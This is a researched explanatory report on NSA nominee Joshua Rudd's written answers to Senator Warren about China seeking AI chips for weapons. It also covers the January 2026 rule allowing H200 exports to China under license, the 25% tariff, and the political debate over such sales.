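# Joshua Rudd's warning that China seeks AI chips for weapons

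## The nominee, the chips and the export rules

On 11 February 2026, Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, released written answers from Lt. Gen. Joshua Rudd, President Donald Trump's nominee to lead the National Security Agency (NSA) and US Cyber Command. Rudd agreed with her that China is "aggressively" seeking advanced AI chips to speed up its work on AI-enhanced weapons.

Four weeks earlier, the Trump administration had created a legal way to sell one such chip, Nvidia's H200, to buyers in China. The officer Trump had nominated was therefore describing Chinese demand for these chips as a military danger just after Trump's Commerce Department had agreed to meet part of it. Chalfant (2026) broke the story for the news site Semafor in *NSA pick warns of China pursuing AI chips for weapons*. *In Responses to Warren, Trump CYBERCOM and NSA Nominee Warns About China* (2026), a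 press release from the Senate Banking Committee's Democrats, contains the full exchange.

### The nominee and the senator

The NSA gathers foreign intelligence from communications and other electronic signals, and it protects the government's most sensitive computer systems. Cyber Command, which is part of the armed forces, defends the Pentagon's networks, trains cyber units for the other military commands and conducts operations against adversaries' networks. Rudd described both organizations in similar terms in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Advance Policy Questions for Lieutenant General Joshua M. Rudd, USA*, a questionnaire he completed before his January 2026 hearing.

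One officer runs both the NSA and Cyber Command, an arrangement known as the "dual hat". This is partly because both have their headquarters at Fort Meade, Maryland, and Cyber Command long depended on the NSA's staff, networks and intelligence to operate, according to the Heritage Foundation (2019). Some defense officials told government auditors that a single leader speeds up decisions and improves coordination. Others worried, according to the GAO's *The Evolution of CYBERCOM* (2017), that the job is too broad for one person and that the NSA might favor Cyber Command over other commands that need its help.

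Rudd was deputy commander of US Indo-Pacific Command, which covers China and the waters around Taiwan, when he was nominated. He had spent most of his 32-year career in special operations and joint commands and had no direct background in cyber operations. Senators pressed him on this at his hearing, where Angus King of Maine complained, "You don't have any opinion on cyber policy," according to The Record's *NSA, Cyber Command nominee defends record during Senate hearing*. In his opening statement, Rudd had told the committee that he had worked with the intelligence and capabilities of the NSA and Cyber Command for decades. The Senate confirmed him 71 to 29 on 10 March 2026, according to Defense One's *NSA, Cyber Command get a permanent leader, ending 11-month gap* (2026).

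Rudd's daily work was preparing for a possible war with China, so he was well placed to judge what the Chinese military wants. But he was not a specialist in semiconductors or export policy, and neither of his new posts gives him authority over export licenses.

Warren could question Rudd because she sits on the Armed Services Committee, which held his January hearing. Senators may send nominees written questions, and the answers become part of the confirmation record. Warren is also the ranking member, or senior minority member, of the Banking Committee, which oversees export controls. That is why she sent a nominee for a cyber post a page of questions about chips. She had already urged Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick not to approve H200 exports, and had invoked a provision of export control law to make the administration turn over information on its decision.

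### What an AI chip does

An AI chip is a processor that performs many simple calculations at once, mostly multiplications and additions on large grids of numbers. Companies usually install these chips by the thousand in data centers. The noun "compute" means the amount of calculation that someone has available or uses.

AI models need compute for training and for inference. In training, chips process enormous quantities of text, images or other data and adjust the model's billions of internal numbers until its output improves. A large training run can occupy thousands of chips for weeks or months, so it benefits from fast arithmetic and fast links between chips. Inference is the use of the trained model, for example to answer a question or pick out vehicles in drone footage. A single answer takes a tiny fraction of the compute used in training. But a language model must read its internal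 numbers from memory again for each word or word fragment it produces, so the size and speed of the memory often matter more than arithmetic speed.

The H200 is strong on memory. Nvidia lists it with 141 gigabytes, which the chip can read at 4.8 terabytes per second. A model with 70 billion internal numbers, the size of the Llama 2 model Nvidia uses in its own comparisons, fills 140 gigabytes at two bytes per number. It fits on one H200 with almost no memory left to work with, and the chip can read through the whole model about 34 times a second.

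The H200 can perform 989 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers, the same as the H100, the earlier chip in Nvidia's Hopper generation. It is more or less an H100 with larger and faster memory. Nvidia's headline figure for the H200, 1,979 trillion, is a best case that counts a shortcut for skipping zeros.

The H200 is much faster than the H20, a Hopper chip that Nvidia cut down to fit under US limits for China. The analyst Richard Windsor, whom Mobile World Live quoted in April 2025, put the H20's compute at about 14% of the H100's. On that estimate, an H200 does arithmetic about seven times as fast as an H20. Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, is faster still. A comparison table by the GitHub user the-dsvolk lists the Blackwell B200 at 2,250 trillion operations per second and 192 gigabytes of memory, so its arithmetic is a little more than twice as fast as the H200's. The H200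 was therefore no longer Nvidia's best chip by the time Trump approved its sale, but it was much closer in speed to the best than to the H20.

### How an export license works

An export license is government permission to ship a controlled product to a named foreign buyer, often with conditions. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes the rules on which products need a license and decides on applications after consulting other agencies. Its main authority comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018.

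The review policy that BIS applies to a product affects both how officials judge applications and how many companies apply. Under a presumption of denial, officials refuse an application unless the applicant persuades them otherwise, so few companies apply. Under case-by-case review, officials make no such presumption, though they can still refuse. When BIS moved the H200 from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, it expected the change alone to add about 100 applications a year.

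BIS can also act against particular companies. Its Entity List names foreign organizations that face extra license requirements, and a committee from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments decides who goes on it. After a shipment, US officials can visit the buyer, if the host government cooperates, to check for diversion, which happens when an exported product goes to a user or place that its license or the law does not allow. In October 2022 BIS adopted a policy of putting companies on its lists when their governments stall such checks for too long.

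### From the first controls to the H200 decision

The controls on AI chips for China began in 2022. According to a May 2026 filing by Nvidia, the US government imposed license requirements on the company's A100 and H100 chips that August. General rules followed on 7 October. In *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), the Bureau of Industry and Security said China was using advanced chips and supercomputers to produce weapons of mass destruction and other advanced military systems, to make faster and more accurate military decisions, and to improve autonomous military systems. It also cited surveillance and human rights abuses. Rudd's claim about China in his answer to Warren was therefore not new, since the US government had been restricting chips on those grounds for more than three years.

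The 2022 rules required licenses for chips above certain performance thresholds, so Nvidia sold China slower variants, the A800 and H800, that fell just below them. In October 2023 the government extended the license requirements to those chips, and Nvidia switched to the H20. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration published a much broader scheme, the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licenses for advanced chips worldwide. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule.

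By then the US government had tightened the rules for China itself. It told Nvidia on 9 April 2025 that the H20 would need a license, and on 14 April that the requirement would last indefinitely, according to the summary of Nvidia's disclosure in MLex's *Nvidia faces license requirement as US restricts H20 chip sales to China* (2025). The requirement stopped the trade in practice, and people commonly call it the H20 ban. The government said it was worried that the chips could end up in a Chinese supercomputer. It defined the restricted class by memory bandwidth and the speed of the links between chips, the two features that can make a chip valuable even when its arithmetic is weak. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and purchase commitments.

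The ban lasted about three months. In July, after heavy lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, the administration assured the company that sales could resume, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. Licenses for the H20 followed in August. In a new kind of arrangement, officials said they expected the government to receive 15% or more of the revenue, but they never put this into a published regulation.

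On 8 December 2025 Trump went much further, announcing on social media that the United States would allow H200 sales to approved customers in China. Fortune (2025) reported that Blackwell and the coming Rubin generation remained off limits. Trump's post gave the government's cut as "$25%", which a White House official confirmed meant 25%, according to *US to allow Nvidia H200 chip shipments to China, Trump says*, a wire report carried by ARY News.

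### The rule of January 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) turned the announcement into law with a rule, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on 15 January 2026. The rule replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for exports of the H200, AMD's MI325X and weaker chips from the United States to users in China or Macau, but it did not itself approve any sales.

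To qualify, a chip must stay within two technical limits. The first is a ceiling of 21,000 on "total processing performance", which is roughly a chip's ordinary peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The H200 scores about 15,800 (989 times 16), while a B200 would score 36,000. The second is a ceiling of 6,500 gigabytes per second on memory bandwidth, and the H200 has 4,800. The chip must also have been on commercial sale in the United States when BIS published the rule, which prevents manufacturers from designing a new chip to fall just within the limits.

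Several conditions protect American buyers. The exporter must certify that sales to China will not delay any order from a customer in the United States or use factory capacity that would otherwise make equally or more advanced chips for US customers. The total processing performance of a given chip sold to China also may not exceed 50% of what the exporter has shipped to US customers for use in the United States. If Nvidia had delivered a million H200s in the United States, it could send up to half a million to China. The US total counts all shipments from the chip's first commercial US shipment to the date of the application, including those made in years when China could not legally buy the chip.

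The conditions on users address Rudd's concern most directly. The exporter must confirm that the chips are not for military or military-intelligence users or uses, or for nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons. The rule also covers remote access, since customers can rent chips over the internet. The exporter must give BIS a list of intended remote users in China and seven other places, including Russia, Iran and North Korea, and of users whose parent companies are headquartered there. It must also submit the Chinese buyer's procedures for screening its own customers and describe the site's physical security. A buyer that rents out computing power may not give a barred military user remote access to algorithms trained on the chips, and may not share a trained model's weights with users whom the license application did not disclose, unless BIS agrees.

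Much of this information has to come from the Chinese buyer through the exporter. BIS promised to "routinely confirm" the relevant parts of the certifications using methods it considers appropriate, but the rule sets no schedule for inspections in China.

An independent laboratory headquartered in the United States must also test a sample from every shipment, on US soil, to confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the application stated. The test does not check who uses the chips. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), argued in the bureau's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) that sales under these controls "will strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

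### How the government takes its 25%

The rule contains no revenue share. The government collects its money through a separate measure, which Trump signed on 14 January and which took effect on the same day as the rule. The Federal Register's *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026) sets a 25% tariff on imports of certain advanced chips, with exemptions for US data centers, research, startups, public agencies and most other domestic uses. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action on Certain Advanced Computing Chips* (2026) lists the H200 among the covered chips. It gives the tariff's purpose as reducing American dependence on foreign factories and does not contain the word "China".

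Nvidia's advanced chips are made in Taiwan, but they must enter the United States before going to Chinese customers, because the new policy covers only exports from the United States and requires a laboratory test there. The tariff then applies, since chips that are not for American use get no exemption. Importers can often reclaim the duty on goods they re-export, but the proclamation does not allow this for the chips.

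The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and a tax on imports avoids that problem, at least in form. A tariff is a share of the chips' declared value at the border, which may differ from the price the Chinese customer pays, so "25% of revenue" only approximates what the government gets. Nvidia has warned investors that it may be unable to pass the cost on to customers. The government granted the first H200 licenses in February 2026, the same month Warren published Rudd's answers.

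## What Rudd told Senator Warren, answer by answer

Warren sent Rudd seven questions, six of which could be answered yes or no. He gave a clear yes to four of those six and a hedged yes to another. When she asked about China's access to the H200, he said neither yes nor no. The Senate Banking Committee release includes the exchange, so readers can check how much of the headline came from Rudd rather than Warren.

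### Chips for American forces

Warren first asked whether advanced AI chips are "the building blocks of AI superiority" and "integral to modern military applications". Rudd said yes to both. He cited unmanned systems, cyber defense networks, logistics and battlefield intelligence analysis as American examples.

Warren took both phrases from Nicholas Ganjei, the US attorney for the Southern District of Texas. He is quoted in the Justice Department's December 2025 press release, *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, which announced a case about Nvidia H100 and H200 chips smuggled to China. So when Rudd agreed that "advanced AI chips" fit the description, he was endorsing words that one of Trump's own prosecutors had used for the H200 and the closely related H100, though Warren did not tell him this in her question.

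Warren had already raised the phrases with the Commerce Department. In a letter of 12 December 2025, which the Senate Banking Committee (2025) published, she and six other Democratic senators asked Commerce Secretary Lutnick whether he agreed with the phrases. Ten days later she and Representative Gregory Meeks quoted "integral to modern military applications" to Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS. They argued that H200 licenses would conflict with the Export Control Reform Act (Office of Congressman Gregory Meeks, *House Foreign Affairs Ranking Member Meeks and Warren Invoke Power Under Statute*, 2025). That law makes it US policy to restrict exports that would contribute significantly to another country's military potential.

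The phrases help Warren because the Commerce Department will have trouble calling the H200 harmless if the Justice Department describes it this way. But Ganjei was a prosecutor explaining why his case mattered, not an analyst assessing a foreign army. In the same release, the Justice Department also described the chips as having both civilian and military uses, a line Warren did not quote. Ganjei's words support the view that modern armies need chips of this kind, but they don't indicate how many of the chips China buys would end up with its army.

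Warren then asked whether the Pentagon's "innovation and lethality" suffer when it and its weapons suppliers wait weeks or months for the latest AI chips. Rudd answered that such delays "would undoubtedly impair" both, by holding up the use of AI in weapons such as autonomous drones, and could let adversaries move faster. Warren also asked whether chipmakers hurt the Pentagon if they put access to China's market ahead of supplying American companies, national laboratories and startups. Rudd replied that this could impair military procurement, "but I am not aware of this occurring".

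Warren was seeking support for an argument she and Senator Andy Kim had made in a letter to Lutnick on 3 December 2025, also published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025). They wrote that H200 sales to China would come "directly at the expense" of American startups, universities and national laboratories competing for the same chips. Warren was also co-sponsoring the GAIN AI Act, a bill to give American buyers priority. Rudd agreed with the hypothetical part of her argument but declined to provide the fact on which it depended.

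His answer is not strong evidence against her either. A deputy commander in the Pacific would be unlikely to hear that a startup in Texas had waited an extra month for its order. The government granted the first H200 licenses only in February, so sales under the new rule had hardly had time to cause delays. Warren had also asked him about "the latest" chips, and the H200 is a generation old. Selling H200s to China would slow the Pentagon only if making them took factory capacity from newer chips, or if the Pentagon and its suppliers wanted H200s themselves.

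### The sentence about Chinese weapons

Rudd made the news with his reply to Warren's question about what China wants the chips for. He kept most of her wording, with a few important changes.

| | Warren's question | Rudd's answer |
|---|---|---|
| What China is doing | "seeking to acquire" | "aggressively seeking to acquire" |
| What it wants | "advanced AI chips" | "advanced AI chips" |
| How the chips relate to the weapons | "that could accelerate" | "to accelerate" |
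| The weapons | "its efforts to build A.I.-enhanced weapons" | "its development of AI-enhanced weapons" |
| Their possible use | "that could someday be deployed against American soldiers" | nothing |

Rudd himself used the word "aggressively," but it adds no information because he did not describe what China was doing to get the chips.

The change from "that could accelerate" to "to accelerate" is bigger. Warren had asked about a possible effect, but Rudd's answer was about purpose, meaning that China wants the chips in order to build weapons faster. If a Chinese shopping site bought a thousand AI chips to recommend shoes, Warren's wording would cover the purchase, because the chips could accelerate weapons work if the company later rented them to a military laboratory. Rudd's wording would not cover it. Warren's wording requires evidence only that the chips are useful to weapons designers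 and that the designers could get access to them, while Rudd's requires evidence of what the buyers intend, which he did not give.

He also wrote of "China" as if it were a single buyer with a single aim. That is reasonable for the PLA's own purchases but may be wrong for a private company's, and he did not separate the two in that sentence.

Someone probably condensed a long question containing a quotation into one sentence and cut "that could" in the process. Rudd then added that he would "move USCYBERCOM forward to meet this challenge", so the remedy he had in mind was a better-prepared Cyber Command, and he did not mention export controls.

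Rudd also did not define "AI-enhanced weapons." The term could cover a drone that picks its own targets, a missile with better guidance, or software that finds security flaws in a computer network. These need very different amounts of compute, so a reader cannot tell from his answer how much difference a given number of chips would make.

The phrase about weapons that might face American soldiers was not Warren's either. She put it in quotation marks but did not say whom she was quoting. The spelling suggests the *New York Times*. Her 12 December letter to Lutnick cites four *Times* articles, and the three with the term in their headlines spell it "A.I.", while headlines from Reuters, the Associated Press and the *Wall Street Journal* in the same footnotes have "AI". The fourth *Times* article, by David Sanger, appeared the day after Trump announced the H200 decision, and the letter cites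 it for the claim that China wants H200s for uses that include military and cyber operations. It is the best candidate for the source, though this is an inference from footnotes. If it is right, the best-known sentence in Rudd's answers began as a reporter's description, which Warren turned into a question and Rudd into a statement of China's aims.

### The question about the H200

In her next question, Warren wrote that the administration was "set to greenlight" H200 sales to China, reminded Rudd of the Justice Department's description of the chip, and asked whether China's access to it was a vulnerability for national security and the military's "readiness and lethality".

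Rudd answered in two sentences. He wrote that American companies are designing AI chips so quickly that "it is imperative that we keep pace with industry", and that, if confirmed, he would continue to partner with American chip manufacturers. He did not answer yes or no, and he did not mention China, the H200 or exports.

On a generous reading, Rudd may have meant, though he did not write it, that the American military stays ahead by adopting each new generation of chips quickly, so it matters less if China gets an older one. That would be a real position that supporters of the sales could use, and stating it would have taken him only one more sentence.

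He was more likely avoiding the question, because his earlier answers had made it hard to say no. He had agreed that advanced AI chips are integral to modern military applications and that China wants them for weapons. The H200 is an advanced AI chip. To deny that China's access to it was a vulnerability, he would have had to argue that the H200 is too old to matter, that China would get equally good chips anyway, or that license conditions will keep the chips away from the PLA. Others in the wider debate make these arguments, but Rudd made none of them. Saying yes would have put a serving officer on record against a decision by the president who had just nominated him. Rudd also had reason to be guarded because the last permanent holder of the job, Gen. Timothy Haugh, had lost it in April 2025 after the far-right activist Laura Loomer pushed for his firing, according to Defense One.

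Rudd had behaved in much the same way at his Armed Services hearing on 15 January 2026, the day the H200 rule took effect. Senator King complained about Rudd's lack of opinions in an exchange that began with a question about whether the NSA and Cyber Command should develop a policy of deterring attacks through offensive cyber operations. According to Defense One's *Rudd defends qualifications to lead NSA, Cyber Command at confirmation hearing* (2026), Rudd replied that he did not know "if that's my role to have that opinion". King asked whether he was "simply a lever puller". In his written answers to the committee, Rudd also deferred to the administration on the full value of Section 702, the law that lets the NSA target foreigners' communications abroad without a warrant.

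A general has a respectable reason for this kind of reticence, because in the American system civilians decide policy and officers carry it out, and campaigning against an export decision would be overstepping. That reason applies better to King's question than to Warren's. She asked Rudd whether China's having the chips would weaken the American military, not whether the United States should sell them, and judging what makes the Chinese military more dangerous was a large part of his work at Indo-Pacific Command.

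Warren's last two questions were about how competition among technology companies affects the Pentagon's cyber programs. Rudd agreed that competition helps, saying it lowers costs and produces better security tools. He added that the department should encourage competition at home while limiting its reliance on foreign suppliers. Warren didn't mention China or chips in either question. She may have had Nvidia in mind, since she and Kim accused the company in their letter of using "its market power and political influence" to bend public policy, but Rudd's answers are too general to support that accusation.

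### How much weight the statement can bear

As deputy commander in the Pacific, Rudd would have seen classified assessments of the PLA, and his answer may well be based on them. But he cited no intelligence and gave no example of a weapon, a military unit or a purchase, so readers have only his position as a reason to believe the claim.

Rudd's answer is also weaker evidence because of how the question was asked. Warren gave him a statement and asked whether he agreed, and he repeated most of it. Nominees want to please the senators who will vote on them, and agreeing with this statement carried little risk for Rudd. The administration had not denied that the PLA wants AI chips, so his answer was not an admission against its interest. Its own January rule requires exporters to certify that the chips are not for military users, which suggests that officials expected the PLA to try to get them.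 The Justice Department had gone further in a November 2025 announcement about another smuggling case, which Warren and Kim quote in their letter. It linked China's demand for such chips to "military modernization efforts" and to the design and testing of weapons of mass destruction.

Rudd's January answers to the Senate Armed Services Committee are a useful check on his answers to Warren, because the committee's question didn't suggest a reply. It asked how he would assess the AI capabilities of US adversaries and close competitors. He wrote that China and others were spending enormous sums to lead the world in AI and were "intent on applying the technology for military purposes with few legal or policy checks". So he had already said that China wanted AI for military purposes a month before Warren released his answers to her.

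Even in January, Rudd was describing an assumption as much as a finding. He continued that "we must assume" adversaries are pursuing AI with an urgency that "matches or exceeds our own". That is a sensible rule for a military planner, because underestimating an enemy is more dangerous than overestimating one. It is less useful to someone weighing the benefits and harms of a particular sale, who needs the most accurate estimate available rather than the most cautious one.

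Neither the committee nor Rudd mentioned chips or export controls in the January document, which contains 120 questions. The committee cited R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, as a reason for Cyber Command to adopt AI faster. Rudd attributed China's rapid advances in critical technologies to state investment, theft of intellectual property and the exploitation of open academic and commercial collaboration. The last of these might include chip purchases, but he did not say so. When asked about funding for AI in cyber operations, he listed secure data, resilient infrastructure, common technical standards and a skilled workforce.

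His discussion of AI in cyber operations is more specific than anything he told Warren about weapons. He expected AI to help American forces exploit weaknesses in networks and to increase the speed and scale of their operations. He wrote that adversaries could use it in the same ways, and that it could make attacks cheaper for others who wish the United States harm. Cyber operations were the military use of AI closest to his new job and might have made a good concrete answer to Warren's question about weapons, but he did not use them in that answer.

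Rudd's answers therefore give more support to the claim that China means to use AI for military purposes, which he volunteered, than to the claim that it is buying chips for that reason, which appears only where Warren suggested it. His answer about chip purchases should barely change the mind of someone who already knew why BIS imposed the 2022 controls, and it is almost no help in deciding whether to sell H200s.

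### How Warren and the press presented the answers

Warren began her statement by describing Rudd as a senior military officer, nominated by Trump, who "is warning" about China and chips. She then said that the administration "has failed to take these risks seriously" and promised to keep working on bipartisan legislation. Her description of Rudd's position is close to what he wrote, though "warning" suggests that he raised the matter himself. The criticism of the administration is her own conclusion. Rudd had not criticized it, and he changed the subject when she invited him to. To its credit, her office published his reply about the H200 along with the rest, but her statement does not mention it.

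In the release's headline, Rudd also warns about "advanced American AI chips". Neither Warren, in her question about weapons, nor Rudd, in his answer, called the chips American. Most readers would assume they were, since Nvidia is American and Warren was plainly asking about Nvidia. But China also has its own chipmakers, and Rudd did not say that it depends on American chips when he said that it wants advanced ones.

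Chalfant got the answers first, presumably from Warren's office, since the story already included a line from the senator's statement. The story, only a few paragraphs long, appeared just before 5 a.m. on 11 February. Chalfant included Rudd's sentence about weapons and said he was replying to written questions. Chalfant also wrote one sentence on the opposing view, that overly strict controls give the market to Chinese competitors, and mentioned that Beijing had put its own limits on H200 purchases. The story does not report that Warren had asked Rudd about the H200 or how he replied.

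The Indian news agency IANS ran a longer account the next day. *China seeks US AI chips for weapons* included six of Rudd's seven answers, including both bland ones about competition. It left out his reply about the H200 and never named the chip or mentioned Trump's decision to allow its sale. The story included Rudd's remark that he was not aware of chipmakers favoring China, which is less convenient for Warren than the rest.

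These stories misled readers by leaving out Rudd's evasive answer, though the omission is understandable because the answer contained little to quote. Someone who saw only these stories would think that Trump's nominee had opposed Trump's chip policy, or at least had come close. In the full exchange, he agreed with a general proposition that the administration could also accept, and said nothing about the policy.

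### Confirmation and the months since

Chips do not seem to have played a part in the fight over Rudd's confirmation. Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, had placed a hold on the nomination, a step that lets a single senator object to the usual quick approval procedure. Wyden argued that the NSA needs a director with experience of signals intelligence around the world and that Rudd "does not have that experience". The Senate's Republican leader, John Thune, got around the hold by calling a procedural vote, which Rudd won 68 to 28 on 9 March 2026. The Senate confirmed him the next day.

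Miller (2026), in *Senate confirms Joshua Rudd for Cyber Command*, also attributed the opposition to Rudd's lack of cyber experience and noted that the vote promoted him to general. The other concern was surveillance. At the January hearing, Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, asked him to affirm that the NSA would not spy on Americans at home, and he promised to follow the Constitution and the law. His supporters cited his service record. Tom Cotton, the Arkansas Republican who chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee, called him a war hero and the right person to protect the country from Iranian, Russian and Chinese cyberattacks.

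In office, Rudd has concentrated on China and AI. He had told the Armed Services Committee in January that he wanted to direct more of both organizations' resources and intelligence collection at China and to speed up their use of AI. In September 2026 he told the NSA's staff about a sweeping reorganization. Matishak (2026), in *Thorough reorganization at NSA will create five 'mission centers'*, reported from unnamed sources that the agency would replace its directorates with centers for China, cybersecurity, AI, combat support and global intelligence, and that Rudd had allowed 30 days for the change. The aim was to get intelligence to battlefields faster. Two of the sources, a current and a former official, said the agency's leaders knew that moving so quickly would "break things".

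*NSA plans major reorganization with new AI, China and cyber centers* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the work would probably begin in October. That month, former NSA director Paul Nakasone called the overhaul "probably needed", given faster cyberthreats and competition in AI, but warned that its success would depend on execution and on a workforce facing a wave of retirements, according to *Former NSA chief Nakasone says agency overhaul is 'probably needed'* (Otto, 2026).

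Rudd does not appear to have made any widely reported remark about chip sales since taking office, though the subject may have come up when he testified before the Armed Services Committee again on 28 April 2026. His reply to Warren lacked evidence of who in China is ordering AI chips and what they plan to do with them. His agency, the NSA, might learn this by intercepting communications, but most of what it learns will stay classified.

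## The main views on selling AI chips to China

Hardly anyone in American politics wants China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), to have American AI chips. At a Senate Banking Committee hearing on 3 December 2026, Warren said she had yet to meet an American of either party who would let the Chinese military use American AI against the United States. She said the only exceptions were people like Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and his friends in the Trump administration (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

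Huang and the administration would reject that description. They support selling older chips to Chinese companies because they think the sales strengthen the United States. They disagree with Warren mainly about what happens after a chip reaches a Chinese buyer.

### Keeping advanced chips from China

Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, gave one of the fullest versions of the case against sales at a hearing on 14 January 2026. His speech, in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast Delivers Opening Remarks at Hearing* (2026), contains an argument with three premises:

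1. AI affects military power. It supports command, intelligence, cyber operations and autonomous weapons, and so it can decide "who sees first, who decides first, and who strikes first".
2. China is short of compute. It can't make the best AI chips in large numbers, and if it tries to make 100, Mast said, "they're lucky if they get 30 of them to work".
3. China's military can draw on the compute of private companies. Mast named DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent as companies that work for the Chinese Communist Party and its armed forces.

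If all three claims are true, a chip sold to Alibaba can add to China's military power even if it never enters a military base. Mast concluded that Congress should review chip exports the way it reviews sales of fighter jets and missiles.

The third premise depends on military-civil fusion, China's policy of making civilian technology, companies and research available to its military. A cloud company might rent computing time to a weapons laboratory, or the army might adopt a model that the company trained for its own customers. In either case, American officials would learn little from the name on the export license about who benefits.

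Mast also argued that because AI helps to improve AI, "the further you get ahead, the further you get ahead". If he is right, a delay now sets China back more than the same delay would later, which is a reason to withhold even chips that are a generation old.

The argument is much weaker on how much each sale helps the military. Mast himself said that "not every chip sale is a military sale", though he thought many were. If the PLA has priority access to all the compute in China, it would already have most of what it wants, and another thousand H200s would go to the next customer, perhaps a video app. Imported chips help the PLA most if it has to compete with civilian users. Supporters of controls can reply that the PLA also benefits from what civilians make with their chips, above all trained models, which it can copy at almost no cost. This is a better argument than the comparison with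 missiles, but it makes the military value of any one sale very hard to estimate.

Supporters of this position give different reasons. Warren emphasizes corporate greed and the needs of American buyers as well as the PLA. At a news conference during Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, she said Congress should set chip policy by law and Huang "should be nowhere near the negotiating table", according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, accused Trump at the same event of handing China the technology it needs to win the AI race.

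Republicans who agree with Warren on chips tend to avoid attacking Trump. Before Howard Lutnick became commerce secretary, Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri joined Warren in a letter asking him to restrict the H20 and similar chips and to crack down on smuggling, according to the Senate Banking Committee release that contains Rudd's answers. Senator Jim Banks of Indiana sponsored the GAIN AI Act with her. Mast presented his bill as a continuation of Trump's limits on the best chips. When David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, attacked the bill, Mast replied on X that Sacks could advise Trump to sell H200s if he wanted, but "I advise the opposite", according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026).

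Outside Congress, advocacy groups make much the same case. Americans for Responsible Innovation noted in a fact sheet it gave Republicans on Mast's committee that China had admitted it could not beat the United States in AI without better chips, according to Axios' *Bill to curb chip sales to China advances out of committee* (2026). FDD Action (2026), the lobbying arm of the hawkish Washington think tank Foundation for Defense of Democracies, describes a "global AI arms race with the Chinese Communist Party".

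### Selling older chips under license

Huang set out his principles in his written testimony for the December hearing, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026). He wrote that the United States is best served "when the world's AI infrastructure is built on American technology", and that it should get the most advanced chips first and have more of them than any other country. The case for selling to China follows from these principles with a few more steps, though neither mentions such sales.

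Some supporters of sales argue that the United States should sell China chips good enough that its developers want them, and keep the best ones at home. Programmers write AI software with tools made for a particular family of chips. Nvidia's tools, called CUDA, are the most widely used, and moving a large project to another company's chips takes time and money. Most Chinese developers will keep using CUDA if they can buy Nvidia chips, but otherwise they will have to learn the tools of Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese rival. Huawei would then have a huge home market without its strongest competitor, and could use the money and experience to improve its chips and sell them abroad. Sales to China also give Nvidia revenue to spend on designing its next generation of chips.

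In July 2025, when the administration was letting H20 sales resume, Lutnick told CNBC that the United States wanted to sell China enough for its developers to get "addicted to the American technology stack", and that the H20 was only Nvidia's fourth-best chip. Five months later Trump approved sales of the much faster H200. Developers are more likely to depend on a better chip, so Lutnick's argument about addiction applies even more to the H200, but his reassurance about quality applies much less. Supporters of sales can't avoid this trade-off, because the features that make a chip attractive to Chinese programmers also make it useful to Chinese weapons laboratories.

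Another of Sacks's objections to Mast's bill was about who should decide. In January 2026 he shared an X post saying the bill would handicap Trump's ability to position the United States favorably against China, and added "Correct". On this view, the president needs to be able to loosen and tighten controls as negotiations with Beijing require. Someone could accept that and still oppose selling any H200s. But this view gives critics like Schumer some grounds for worrying that the administration treats export controls as something to trade.

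The administration also denies that it has been lax. Kush Desai, a White House spokesperson, told Roll Call in September that Trump had put in place "the most rigorous export control regime in modern history" and that Democrats had done nothing while Biden let critical technology go overseas. Desai was right that the Biden administration had allowed Nvidia to sell some chips in China. But it's hard to see how Trump's regime can be the most rigorous when the January rule relaxed the policy on the H200 and every weaker chip.

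By December Huang had stopped publicly arguing for sales. He told senators that the government sets policy and that Nvidia's responsibility "is to comply fully". He had good reason to be careful. On 29 October the *New York Times* had reported that US intelligence officials believed Alice Huang, a former executive at one of Nvidia's large customers in Singapore, was a Chinese intelligence asset who was close to him. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that he acknowledged an affair, resigned on 12 November and returned 11 days later after Trump lobbied Nvidia's board. He testified that he had not believed she was a spy and had never given her confidential information, and Beijing denies that she is one. The affair made Huang a much less effective advocate, but it does not affect whether Chinese programmers would switch to Huawei.

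### Beijing's stated position

Chinese officials describe the controls as a trade issue. In July 2026, after reports that the Senate would add three chip bills to the annual defense bill, Liu Chang, the spokesperson for the Chinese embassy in Washington, gave reporters a statement, quoted in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026). Liu argued that global supply chains grew out of market forces and business choices, so governments that disrupt them hurt everyone. He asked the United States to stop "politicising, weaponising and ideologising" trade and technology and to stop holding back Chinese companies.

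The point about supply chains has some merit, since companies in the Netherlands, Japan and Taiwan also lose business when Washington tightens its rules. But Beijing does not follow the principle consistently. It has overridden the choices of Chinese businesses by setting its own limits on H200 purchases while it builds up Chinese chipmakers.

None of the remarks Chow quoted respond to the American claim that the chips help the PLA. Beijing has addressed military AI separately. In a position paper for a United Nations arms control meeting in December 2021, China called on countries, especially major powers, to develop military AI prudently, to keep weapons under human control and not to seek absolute military advantage through AI. In November 2024 Xi and President Biden agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

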